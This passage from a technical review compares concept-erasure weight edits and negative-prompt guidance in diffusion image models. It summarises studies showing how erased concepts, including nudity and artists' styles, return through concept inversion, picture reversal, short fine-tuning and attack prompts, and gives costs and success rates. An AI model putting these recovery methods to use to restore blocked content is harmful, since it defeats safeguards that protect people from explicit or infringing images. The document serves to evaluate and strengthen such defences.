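Gradient ascent trains the model to make larger errors on pictures of the concept. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model.

UCE and both versions of ESD behave like avoidance. They suppress the concept when a prompt names it, but it often returns when sampling reaches it another way. Concept inversion showed a similar split. It recovered the concept in 71% of images after UCE and 66% after ESD-x, but in about 6% or less after the last three methods in the table. Those three also did the most damage to other concepts, so part of their resistance may come from a general loss of image-generating ability.

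The methods do not fit neatly into these categories. STEREO resisted recovery through noise and learned inputs, but the concept still appeared in a fifth of images when the original model had already run ten denoising steps. ESD may also look weaker here than it should, because Lu and colleagues trained it for 200 steps, while its developers used 1,000.

The noise results need the most caution because Lu and colleagues generated 24 images per prompt with different amounts of noise and kept the one with the highest CLIP similarity to the erased concept. Picking the best of 24 raises the score even if the extra noise does nothing. After ESD-x, the success rate without extra noise was 3.6%. If each of 24 attempts succeeded independently at that rate, at least one would succeed in more than half of all cases. Attempts with the same prompt are not independent, but selection could still explain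 much of the increase. After UCE, an ordinary random sampler without the extra noise brought the concept back in 16.9% of images, compared with 21.9% for the noise test.

Lu and colleagues also argue mathematically that added noise gives the concept a nonzero probability of returning. They assume that the edited model has kept traces of the concept, so their argument isn't evidence that those traces exist.

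Lu and colleagues also hid the centre of a picture of the concept and asked the edited model to fill it in. A classifier still recognised the concept in 69% of images after UCE or ESD-x, compared with 78% for the unmodified model. Even after gradient ascent the figure was 62%. But the hidden square covered only about 19% of the picture, and the classifier was also given the rest. CLIP scores for the filled-in part alone are more informative. They were 29.5 for the unmodified model, 26.9 for UCE, 23.9 for ESD-u and 24.8 for gradient ascent. By this measure ESD-u, which Lu and colleagues classify as avoidance, removed slightly more of the concept than gradient ascent did.

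### Starting from an existing picture

Image-editing tools often run sampling in reverse to turn a finished picture into the noise that would have produced it, then generate a new picture from that noise. *M-ErasureBench* tests whether an erased concept can return this way, and compares this method with text prompts and learned input vectors. The benchmark covers ten everyday categories, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, with 150 images each. The table shows how often, in percent, an object detector found the erased category in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

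| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the concept | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Ring-A-Bell attack prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Vector learned on the edited model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Vector learned on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Picture reversed on the edited model, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Picture reversed on the original model, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |

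Receler's adversarial training protected it against attack prompts and partly against learned vectors, but almost not at all against reversed pictures. Small random changes to the example pictures made vectors learned on the original model more effective, raising their success rate from 41.2% to 74.0% against ESD and from 35.7% to 54.2% against UCE.

The rates for reversed pictures may overstate how much of the concept the model remembers. The starting noise comes from a picture of the concept, and with an empty prompt the sampler more or less retraces the path back to that picture. CFG has no effect here because the prompted and unprompted predictions are the same. A model that had never learned to draw airplanes might therefore still reproduce one from its reversed picture. *M-ErasureBench* has no control with an unfamiliar concept, like the one Pham and colleagues ran for concept inversion.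 The rates fell when the prompt named the concept, although they stayed above 50% on the edited models. The drop is consistent with edits that act mainly when the prompt contains the name.

*M-ErasureBench* tests only weight edits. Judging from the formula for a negative prompt, its weakness should be different. A negative prompt still pushes away from the unwanted concept when the user prompt is empty, whereas an edit tied to the concept's name has little to act on. However, guidance collapse could weaken that push, because the negative and empty predictions are closer together when the latent already contains the concept, such as an airplane. None of these experiments tested this.

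The benchmark's proposed fix, IRECE, also works at inference time, by scrambling the part of the latent associated with the concept. For pictures inverted with the edited model, it reduced how often the concept appeared from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. These edits therefore needed an additional control during sampling to handle an input picture, and the concept still appeared in more than a third of the images.

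### Retraining an edited model on the concept

Someone with the weights can also train the model further. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) tried two forms of short fine-tuning on models edited with ESD and UCE. One reverses ESD's training objective, so that the model moves towards the concept. The other uses DreamBooth, a common way to teach a model a new subject from a few example pictures. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the object, averaged over ten ImageNet classes.

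| Edited with | Original model | After erasure | After reversed training | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

Reversed training fully restored the objects ESD had erased. The paper's text gives 59.03% for reversed training after UCE, but the figures for the ten classes average 48.8%. DreamBooth restored more than half of the original rate for both edits, though it lowered the rate for golf balls on the UCE model from 68.5% to 15.0%.

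Reversed training also restored artists' styles. Erasing five painters with ESD lowered the average CLIP similarity between the images and the style descriptions from 0.219 to 0.093, and reversed training brought it back to 0.217. DreamBooth raised it to 0.666, three times the original model's score, which suggests that DreamBooth taught the model the style from the examples. If so, the result doesn't show that the edited model had kept the style.

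Reversed training took about 200 steps and DreamBooth 500. Liu and Zhang timed both on one concept, the cassette player, using a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Over three runs, reversed training averaged 369 seconds and DreamBooth 245.

A shorter fine-tuning run can be enough to recover a style. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports training small add-on modules for 100 steps on pictures in Van Gogh's style, while the edited weights stayed fixed. Each step used one picture, so the run needed at most 100 of the 2,000 pictures prepared. Afterwards, a detector found the style in 81.5% to 98.5% of images from ESD, UCE and two other edited models. Another edited model, CeFlune, suppressed the style in 99% of images before the training and in none after it.

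AdvUnlearn was much more resistant, with the style returning in only 27.5% of images. But this training changed only the noise-predicting network, and a user could still replace AdvUnlearn's text encoder with the public original.

Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Concept Score Relearning* that retraining also works on newer models. They applied one retraining method to six edited versions each of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-dev and tested them with prompts that tend to produce nudity. The average rate of explicit images rose from 8.6% to 40.3% on Stable Diffusion and from 7.6% to 50.5% on FLUX. With Ring-A-Bell prompts, the same edited models averaged only 13.0% and 20.4%. MACE was the hardest edit to undo on Stable Diffusion, at 20.0%, but the easiest on FLUX, at 58.3%, so an edit's resistance on one model is a poor guide to its resistance on another.

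Tae and colleagues' method needs no outside images, but it uses the unedited model's predictions as the training target. Liu and Zhang's formula for reversed training also appears to take its target from the unedited model. Such training could copy the concept back in, so recovering the concept this way does not prove that the edited model still contained it. The results are better evidence of how little work it takes to undo an edit.

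### Harmless training that brings a concept back

Erased concepts can also return when nobody is trying to recover them. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, call this concept resurgence. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, then trained each edited model for 1,000 steps on pictures that did not show the erased concepts. After erasing 100 celebrities, they trained on 250 pictures of ten other celebrities. After erasing automobiles, ships and birds, they trained on 40 pictures of other things, such as roses and lobsters. The table gives the recognition rates (%) for the erased concepts before and after this training.

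| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 35.5 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

ESD lost nearly all its effect, while UCE lost almost none. The difference was similar on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the rate for celebrities rose from 29.1% to 92.9% for ESD and from 0.2% to 0.4% for UCE. Far less training can be enough, and a MACE model with ten celebrities erased began to generate them again after 20 steps.

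Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE is more stable because its formula maps the erased name directly to a broader concept, such as "a person". UCE did worse on harmful content, even before the later harmless training. On prompts for hate, harassment, violence and self-harm, 64.9% of its images were unsafe right after the edit and 67.0% after that training. ESD's share rose from 54.7% to 84.0%.

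UCE's protection against Van Gogh's style did not survive 100 steps of training on pictures in that style. UCE was stable under training on harmless pictures because, unlike pictures of the concept, they did not push the model to relearn the erased names.

The training images were harmless but similar to what had been erased. For celebrities, they showed the same kind of subject and used prompts of the same form, such as "A portrait of" followed by a name. The experiments are therefore most informative about users who fine-tune a model on material similar to the erased concept.

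Suriyakumar and colleagues also analyse a simplified linear model to explain the effect. Let $C$ be the set of directions that represent the erased concept and $S$ the set of directions in which the new training pulls the weights. They show that the part of the training gradient lying in $C$ has at least the size

$$2\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ measures how much $S$ overlaps with $C$. They conclude that some resurgence is inevitable whenever the two overlap at all. The formula doesn't support such a strong claim, because $\gamma$ is the smallest overlap of any direction in $S$. Suppose the concept occupies one axis of a plane and the new training pulls along both axes. The overlap is large, but the second axis has no part in the concept, so $\gamma = 0$ and the formula guarantees nothing. Any training that spans more directions than the concept does has this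 problem. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the theory.

The fine-tuned models occasionally drew an erased object when the prompt asked for something else, such as an automobile instead of an airplane. This happened for less than 1% of prompts with every method.

### Identifying the erased concept from the weights

An edited model's weights can also reveal which concepts were erased. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, compare the edited weights with the public original and look for the words whose representations best account for the change. Their method, TRACER, needs a list of candidate words that includes the erased concepts, but it doesn't require knowing the editing method or the number of concepts erased. It generates no images and takes seconds.

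Deng and colleagues tested TRACER on 12 editing methods for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and counted a result as correct only if it named every erased concept and no others. TRACER was correct for all UCE models, including those with 20 concepts erased, and for 94% to 100% of ESD models with one to five concepts erased. On Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and two video models, it was correct at least 90% of the time.

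Comparing the images that the two models generate is slower and less accurate than using TRACER. In a test with 1,000 candidate names, where the experimenters supplied the number of erased concepts, image comparison identified 82% of the concepts when ESD had erased one at a time and 16% when it had erased five at once. TRACER identified all of them in both cases.

Developers usually announce the removal of a concept such as nudity, so there is little to hide. Names are more sensitive. If a developer removes certain people at their request, comparing the weights could reveal who asked. Rando and colleagues similarly recovered the hidden words in Stable Diffusion's safety checker from its published vectors.

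A negative prompt in released code is even easier to discover, since anyone can read it. On a hosted service, users can see neither the negative prompt nor the weights. A developer can also block TRACER by never publishing the unedited model, which the method needs for its comparison.

### What a weight edit adds once the weights are public

The main argument for editing weights is that a user cannot simply switch the edit off. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* therefore compares only methods that change the weights themselves and leaves out those that rely on detachable modules, because removing the module undoes the erasure. A user can also switch off negative prompts and safety guidance.

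The fine-tuning results give a measure of how much harder it is to undo an edit.

| Control on a released model | What a user needs to undo it | Measured effort |
|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt or safety guidance | A change to the code or settings | No training |
| Edited text encoder | The public original encoder | No training |
| ESD, objects | Reversed training, apparently with the original model | About 200 steps, 6 minutes |
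| ESD or UCE, objects (partial recovery) | A few example pictures | 500 steps, 4 minutes |
| ESD or UCE, Van Gogh's style | At most 100 example pictures | 100 steps |

Recovering an erased concept therefore takes a few minutes on one graphics card, some example pictures and enough skill to run a training program. Undoing ESD took much less time than applying it, which took Amara and colleagues 53 minutes per concept on an A100. UCE, however, took about 4 seconds to apply and 4 minutes to undo. These comparisons are rough because the experiments used different hardware.

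This barrier will stop some users, but anyone who restores a concept can publish the retrained model for others to download. Nobody needs to do this for Stable Diffusion 1.4, because the unedited model is already public. Editing a public model therefore protects only people who choose to use the edited version. An edit can offer more protection if the developer never released the original, because an attacker then has to train on example pictures instead of the original's predictions.

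Fine-tuning an ESD model on harmless pictures can bring the erased concept back without the user noticing, while UCE withstood this kind of training. A negative prompt is part of the sampling code, so as long as the user keeps that code, the sampler would still push away from the concept after fine-tuning, although the experiments did not test this combination. A negative prompt could therefore be more durable than ESD for users who don't want to recover the concept. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the developer who published the model or the user who trained it further is responsible when a harmless update removes a safeguard, but they leave the question open.

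On a hosted service, users can neither remove the operator's negative prompt nor retrain the model, so the weight edit loses its main advantage. But users gain other ways to recover the concept if the service lets them upload pictures for editing or train custom versions of the model. *M-ErasureBench* shows that an input picture can get past a weight edit even when the attacker has no access to the edited weights. An operator who offers these features needs to test the negative prompt and the weight edit with the same kinds of input.

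## How prompts, detectors and settings decide the comparison

RECE, the closed-form edit that repeatedly finds and erases leftover text vectors, has three published scores against MMA-Diffusion's attack prompts, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Jain and colleagues found that 13.3% of the prompts succeeded, and Choi and colleagues found 69.5%. Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026) found 40.6% in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*. A negative prompt failed on about 45% of the same prompts in both Jain's and Choi's tests, so RECE beats it by 31 points in Jain's and loses to it by 24 in Choi's. The NudeNet threshold cannot explain the reversal, because Choi and colleagues used the stricter one. Other choices must be responsible, and several of them have measurable effects.

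### The words given to each control

SLD's default list covers many harms, while TraSCE's negative prompt covers only nudity. This difference matters because Xiang and colleagues found that SLD was far weaker against nudity with the full list than with only the sexual terms.

Choi and colleagues measured how much the choice of words matters when every list of terms concerns nudity. They first used hand-picked terms, which for SAFREE and TraSCE were the lists supplied with those methods. They then asked Grok, xAI's language model, for the eight keywords most closely related to nudity and sexuality, and repeated the tests with its list (nudity, naked, erotic, sensual, explicit, sexual, lewd, NSFW). Each cell gives the attack success rate in percent with the hand-picked terms, then with Grok's.

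| Control | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | 33.8 / 33.1 | 18.3 / 17.6 | 45.3 / 42.3 |
| SAFREE | 52.9 / 38.4 | 27.5 / 19.0 | 61.1 / 59.6 |
| TraSCE | 29.1 / 26.5 | 13.4 / 12.0 | 49.0 / 50.8 |
| Dynamic negative guidance | 22.5 / 24.5 | 18.3 / 21.8 | 13.9 / 22.9 |
| CRG | 2.6 / 5.3 | 5.9 / 4.9 | 16.4 / 27.1 |

The plain negative prompt's scores barely changed, so they do not seem to depend on a lucky choice of nudity terms. SAFREE improved by 14 points on P4D, and CRG let through about 107 more of the 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts.

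CRG's loss probably comes from how Choi and colleagues chose their seven terms. They took candidates from the SAFREE and TraSCE lists and scored each one against images generated from the P4D and MMA-Diffusion prompts. They then tested the controls on the same two sets, which gave the chosen terms an advantage there. With Grok's terms, CRG did worse on both sets but not on UnlearnDiffAtk, which was not used in the selection. Dynamic negative guidance got worse on all three, so the selection may not explain everything.

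Wording also determines whether TraSCE beats the negative prompt it was designed to fix. With its own list, TraSCE failed on 49.0% of MMA-Diffusion prompts, compared with 45.3% for the negative prompt. When Choi and colleagues gave TraSCE the negative prompt's seven terms, its failure rate fell to 43.1%.

The results of weight edits also depend on wording. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents TICoE, a weight edit that trains on pictures of the concept and on blends of related phrases that GPT-5.0 wrote, such as "gothic church" for "church". To check that the phrases alone did not explain TICoE's results, Li and colleagues gave the same phrases for "gun" to other edits. With these phrases, the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk prompts against UCE fell from 36% to 20%. However, the rate at which a classifier recognised cameras, which the edit should have left alone,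 appears to have fallen from 87% to 40%. The paper does not name the preserved object in this test, but TICoE's score equals its camera score in an earlier one. A longer list of phrases can therefore remove a concept more thoroughly but also do more damage to other concepts.

### Comparing curves instead of default settings

Most controls have a setting that trades erasure against preservation. Testing each method only at its default value makes the result depend partly on the tradeoff each developer chose. Shin and colleagues trained four versions of DUO, which makes it possible to compare curves of erasure against preservation instead.

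On 150 violent I2P prompts, DUO alone blocked 61% at $\beta$ = 250, 75% at 500, 61% at 1,000 and 19% at 2,000. The similarity of its images to the original model's at these settings was 0.32, 0.63, 0.82 and 0.92. DUO did worse at 250 than at 500 on both measures, so testing only 250 would underrate it.

Adding SLD to the weakest DUO edit, at $\beta = 2{,}000$, tripled the share of blocked prompts to 58% but lowered the similarity to 0.83. A stronger DUO edit, at $\beta = 1{,}000$, gave almost the same result without SLD, blocking 61% of prompts at a similarity of 0.82.

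For each minimum similarity in the left-hand column, the table gives the highest share of prompts that any of the four versions blocked while meeting that minimum.

| Similarity required | DUO alone | DUO with SLD | DUO with SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 19% | not reached | not reached |
| 0.80 | 61% | 58% | not reached |
| 0.75 | 61% | 76% | not reached |
| 0.70 | 61% | 76% | 79% |
| 0.60 | 75% | 77% | 79% |

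SLD gives no benefit to an operator who needs a similarity of 0.80, but it blocks 15 points more for one who accepts 0.75. The table selects the best version using the same prompts that measure it, so every column looks better than it should. Four versions also give only a rough curve.

The same method settles a close result between CRG and dynamic negative guidance. In the main comparison by Choi and colleagues, dynamic negative guidance let through 13.9% of MMA-Diffusion prompts and CRG let through 16.4%. When they tried a stronger setting of each, CRG with a safety margin of 2.2 let through 8.3%, and dynamic negative guidance with a temperature of 2.0 let through 7.9%. At these settings, the two had nearly equal CLIP scores, but CRG changed harmless images much less, with an FID of 40.43 compared with 57.25. With a margin of only 1.4, CRG let through 41.7%, little better than a fixed negative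 prompt on this set.

A plain negative prompt also needs a curve over several settings. In the standard rule, the guidance scale controls both the strength of the negative term and how closely the image follows the user's prompt, so the two can't be varied separately. An experimenter can instead run the three-pass rule at several fixed strengths of the negative term, or change the sampling steps at which the negative prompt is active.

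A single combined score is a poor substitute for a curve. Kim and colleagues take the harmonic mean of eight measures of nudity removal, image quality and preservation. Their own method, PAIR, scores 66.8, compared with 64.7 for RECE and 56.0 for ESD. Without the three sets of attack prompts, the same formula gives 58.4 for both PAIR and RECE and 57.9 for ESD. The attack sets therefore account for nearly all of the differences, which the combined score doesn't show.

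### The sampler

The choice of sampler can also change how the methods rank. Choi and colleagues ran their main tests with DDPM, which adds fresh noise at every step, and repeated some of them with DPM-Solver++, which adds none. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Control | P4D, DDPM | P4D, DPM-Solver++ | MMA-Diffusion, DDPM | MMA-Diffusion, DPM-Solver++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 96.0 | 94.9 | 97.2 |
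| Negative prompt | 33.8 | 29.8 | 45.3 | 59.8 |
| TraSCE | 29.1 | 13.9 | 49.0 | 55.4 |
| CRG | 2.6 | 2.0 | 16.4 | 9.9 |

On MMA-Diffusion, the negative prompt did better than TraSCE with one sampler and worse with the other. Changing the sampler also moved TraSCE's P4D result closer to the 4.0% its developers reported, so the sampler may explain part of that gap. It cannot explain the gap on MMA-Diffusion, where they reported 16.6%.

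Preservation scores also changed. CRG's FID against the unprotected model's images fell from 36.05 to 17.57 with DPM-Solver++.

### Detectors and judges

Researchers set different NudeNet thresholds and count different labels as nudity. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at 0.45 in most of their nudity tests, and Choi and colleagues used 0.6. Li and colleagues also used 0.6 but counted nine labels, including exposed feet, armpits and bellies, so an image could count as nudity because of bare feet alone. Kim and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7 and counted four labels, for exposed genitals, anus and female breasts.

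Kim and colleagues prefer a different detector, ImageGuard, a multimodal language model trained to recognise unsafe images, citing findings that older detectors often misclassify generated images. The table gives the percentage of images each detector flagged as nude for the same I2P prompts.

| Method | ImageGuard | NudeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 51.0 | 29.7 |
| RECE | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| ESD | 8.0 | 3.0 |
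| AGE | 8.0 | 4.3 |
| Co-Erasing | 8.3 | 3.7 |
| SPM | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| PAIR | 2.7 | 1.3 |

AGE trains the model to draw a related concept instead of the target, Co-Erasing trains on pictures of the target as well as its name, and SPM trains a very small adapter. Of the five methods PAIR competes with, RECE ranks first with ImageGuard and fourth with NudeNet. The percentages are consistent with 300 images, so RECE beats ESD by only five images with one detector and loses by five with the other. The order of the four middle methods is therefore uncertain, but the detectors clearly differ in how much they flag overall, since ImageGuard flagged 64 more of the unmodified model's images than NudeNet did.

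PAIR comes first under both judges, but Kim and colleagues also used one of them, ImageGuard, to select the nude pictures for PAIR's training. ImageGuard rejected only 27 of 1,100 candidates, so this probably gave PAIR little advantage, but an evaluation by a judge that had no part in the training would remove the doubt.

Multimodal models can also differ from people in how often they choose a method. Kim and colleagues asked 50 people and GPT-5.2 Thinking to choose the best images from four methods in the same 50 cases. People chose PAIR's images 49% of the time, and the model chose them 74% of the time.

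For artists' styles, the choice of judge matters even more. Choi and colleagues had three multimodal models and 30 people identify the artist after each control was used to suppress Van Gogh's style. The table gives the percentage of images they still attributed to him.

| Control | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 95 | 85 | 84 |
| SAFREE | 40 | 25 | 85 | 42 |
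| TraSCE | 40 | 35 | 25 | 43 |
| Negative prompt | 40 | 35 | 20 | 38 |
| Dynamic negative guidance | 15 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| CRG | 10 | 15 | 0 | 26 |

SAFREE beat the negative prompt according to Gemini, tied with it according to GPT-4o, and removed nothing according to Qwen. The test had about 20 images per artist, so one image is worth five percentage points, but the judges' counts for SAFREE differed by as many as 12 images. All the judges agreed that dynamic negative guidance and CRG removed more than the negative prompt. People still recognised Van Gogh in over a quarter of the images from those two controls, far more often than the judge models did.

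The choice of judge can also change how much a baseline appears to harm other concepts. When Choi and colleagues used a negative prompt to suppress Brad Pitt in Stable Diffusion XL, recognition of four other actors fell from 93% to 75% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but only from 100% to 96% with Qwen.

### Preservation sets and preservation scores

Some weight-editing methods use information that guidance lacks. UCE, for example, uses a list of concepts to preserve, so a fair test also needs concepts outside that list.

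PAIR receives much more information than a negative prompt does. Kim and colleagues generated 1,000 nude pictures and used an image editor to make a matching clothed copy of each. PAIR learns to replace the nude version with the clothed one. When they deliberately replaced all 1,000 pairs with faulty ones, such as pairs with the nude and clothed pictures swapped, the share of nude images rose from 2.7% to 11.3%, so much of PAIR's advantage comes from its data. They also kept the pairs with the highest SSIM, a measure of structural similarity between two pictures, and then used SSIM to score how well each method preserved the original image. A negative prompt cannot use such pairs, although Shin and colleagues' learned embedding shows that guidance can use example images.

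How the negative prompt compares with other methods also depends on the metric. On COCO captions, it has a slightly better FID against the original images than ESD but a worse CLIP score (30.49 against 31.39, where higher is better). Choi and colleagues found the same conflict on PartiPrompts, a set of 1,632 simple to complex prompts, where the negative prompt had the second-best FID of five inference-time controls but the lowest CLIP score. A negative prompt apparently keeps images close to the originals overall but weakens their match to the prompt.

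### Replayed and adaptive attacks

Most comparisons replay lists of attack prompts that other researchers have released. P4D optimised its prompts against existing defences, including ESD and SLD, so replaying them does not directly attack newer defences such as TraSCE or CRG. Yin and colleagues' results against ESD suggest that prompts optimised against the defence being tested succeed far more often than replayed ones.

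Testing with a single attack can also rank erasure methods in the wrong order. In Li and colleagues' test of erased guns, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 20% of prompts against ESD and 36% against UCE, while P4D succeeded on 47% against ESD and 8% against UCE. What matters to an operator is the strongest attack on each method, which succeeded on 47% of prompts for ESD and 36% for UCE, so UCE held up better in this test.

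An adaptive attack includes the defence in the search. For a negative prompt or SLD, the search has to match what the model would produce without guidance, as Pham and colleagues did when they adapted concept inversion. For CRG, it also has to keep the concept-presence score below the threshold at which the correction starts. For a filter, it has to find an image that shows the concept and still passes the filter. The experimenter should give every search the same number of tokens, optimisation steps and restarts. Otherwise, a defence can look robust only because the search against it stopped early.

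An attacker on a hosted service cannot calculate gradients but can repeat a prompt with new seeds. If each image has an independent 5% chance of showing the concept, ten images give about a 40% chance that at least one does. Images from the same prompt are not fully independent, so the experimenter has to measure this effect by generating several images per prompt.

### Counting the cost

Guidance adds time to every image, unlike a weight edit, which takes time only once. The table lists the number of network passes for one image with 50 sampling steps. Choi and colleagues measured the times on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an L40S graphics processor.

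| Control | Network passes | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 100 | 3.20 |
| Negative prompt | 100 | 3.20 |
| CRG | 150 | 4.80 |
| Dynamic negative guidance | 150 | 4.82 |
| TraSCE | 150, plus 50 gradients | 11.59 |

A weight edit normally takes the time shown in the first row, unless it adds modules to the network. TraSCE's disadvantage is larger on Stable Diffusion XL, where it takes 25.12 seconds compared with 6.01 for a negative prompt.

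One-off setup time depends on which steps the experimenter counts. PAIR's final fine-tuning takes 7.3 minutes, but generating, filtering and editing the pictures and preparing the initial weights bring the total to 107.8 minutes. Li and colleagues report 2 minutes for UCE, 44 for ESD and 121 for Co-Erasing.

A weight edit takes less total time than guidance once the number of images exceeds the edit's training time divided by the extra time guidance adds per image. Compared with CRG, which adds 1.6 seconds per image, this happens after about 75 images for UCE, 1,650 for ESD and 4,040 for PAIR. These figures are rough because the timings come from different graphics processors. Tuning adds to the difference, since a curve with four strengths requires four training runs for a weight edit but none for guidance.

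### A protocol for a convincing comparison

1. Test the unmodified model, a plain negative prompt, a negative prompt anchored at the empty prediction, SLD, an image filter and the weight edits on the same base model with the same sampler.
2. Give every control the same description of the concept and publish it in full. Repeat the test with a second list from someone who has not seen the test prompts.
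3. Allow each method the same number of trial settings. Choose the settings on separate prompts, and publish the whole curve of erasure against preservation.
4. Score the same images with at least two different kinds of detector, and state the thresholds and labels. Ask people to label a random sample, so that readers can estimate each detector's errors.
5. Report ordinary requests, replayed attack prompts and adaptive attacks separately. Give each attacker the same budget, and include the strongest result against each method.
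6. Measure preservation on everyday captions, on close neighbours of the erased concept and on concepts that no method received in a preservation list.
7. Use several sampling seeds, and train each weight edit more than once. Publish 95% intervals and the result for each prompt, so that readers can compare methods prompt by prompt. With independent samples, about 200 prompts per method give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 10%, but detecting a fall from 20% to 18% takes about 6,000.
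8. Report network passes and seconds per image, together with the full one-off cost of data preparation, training and tuning, all on the same hardware.
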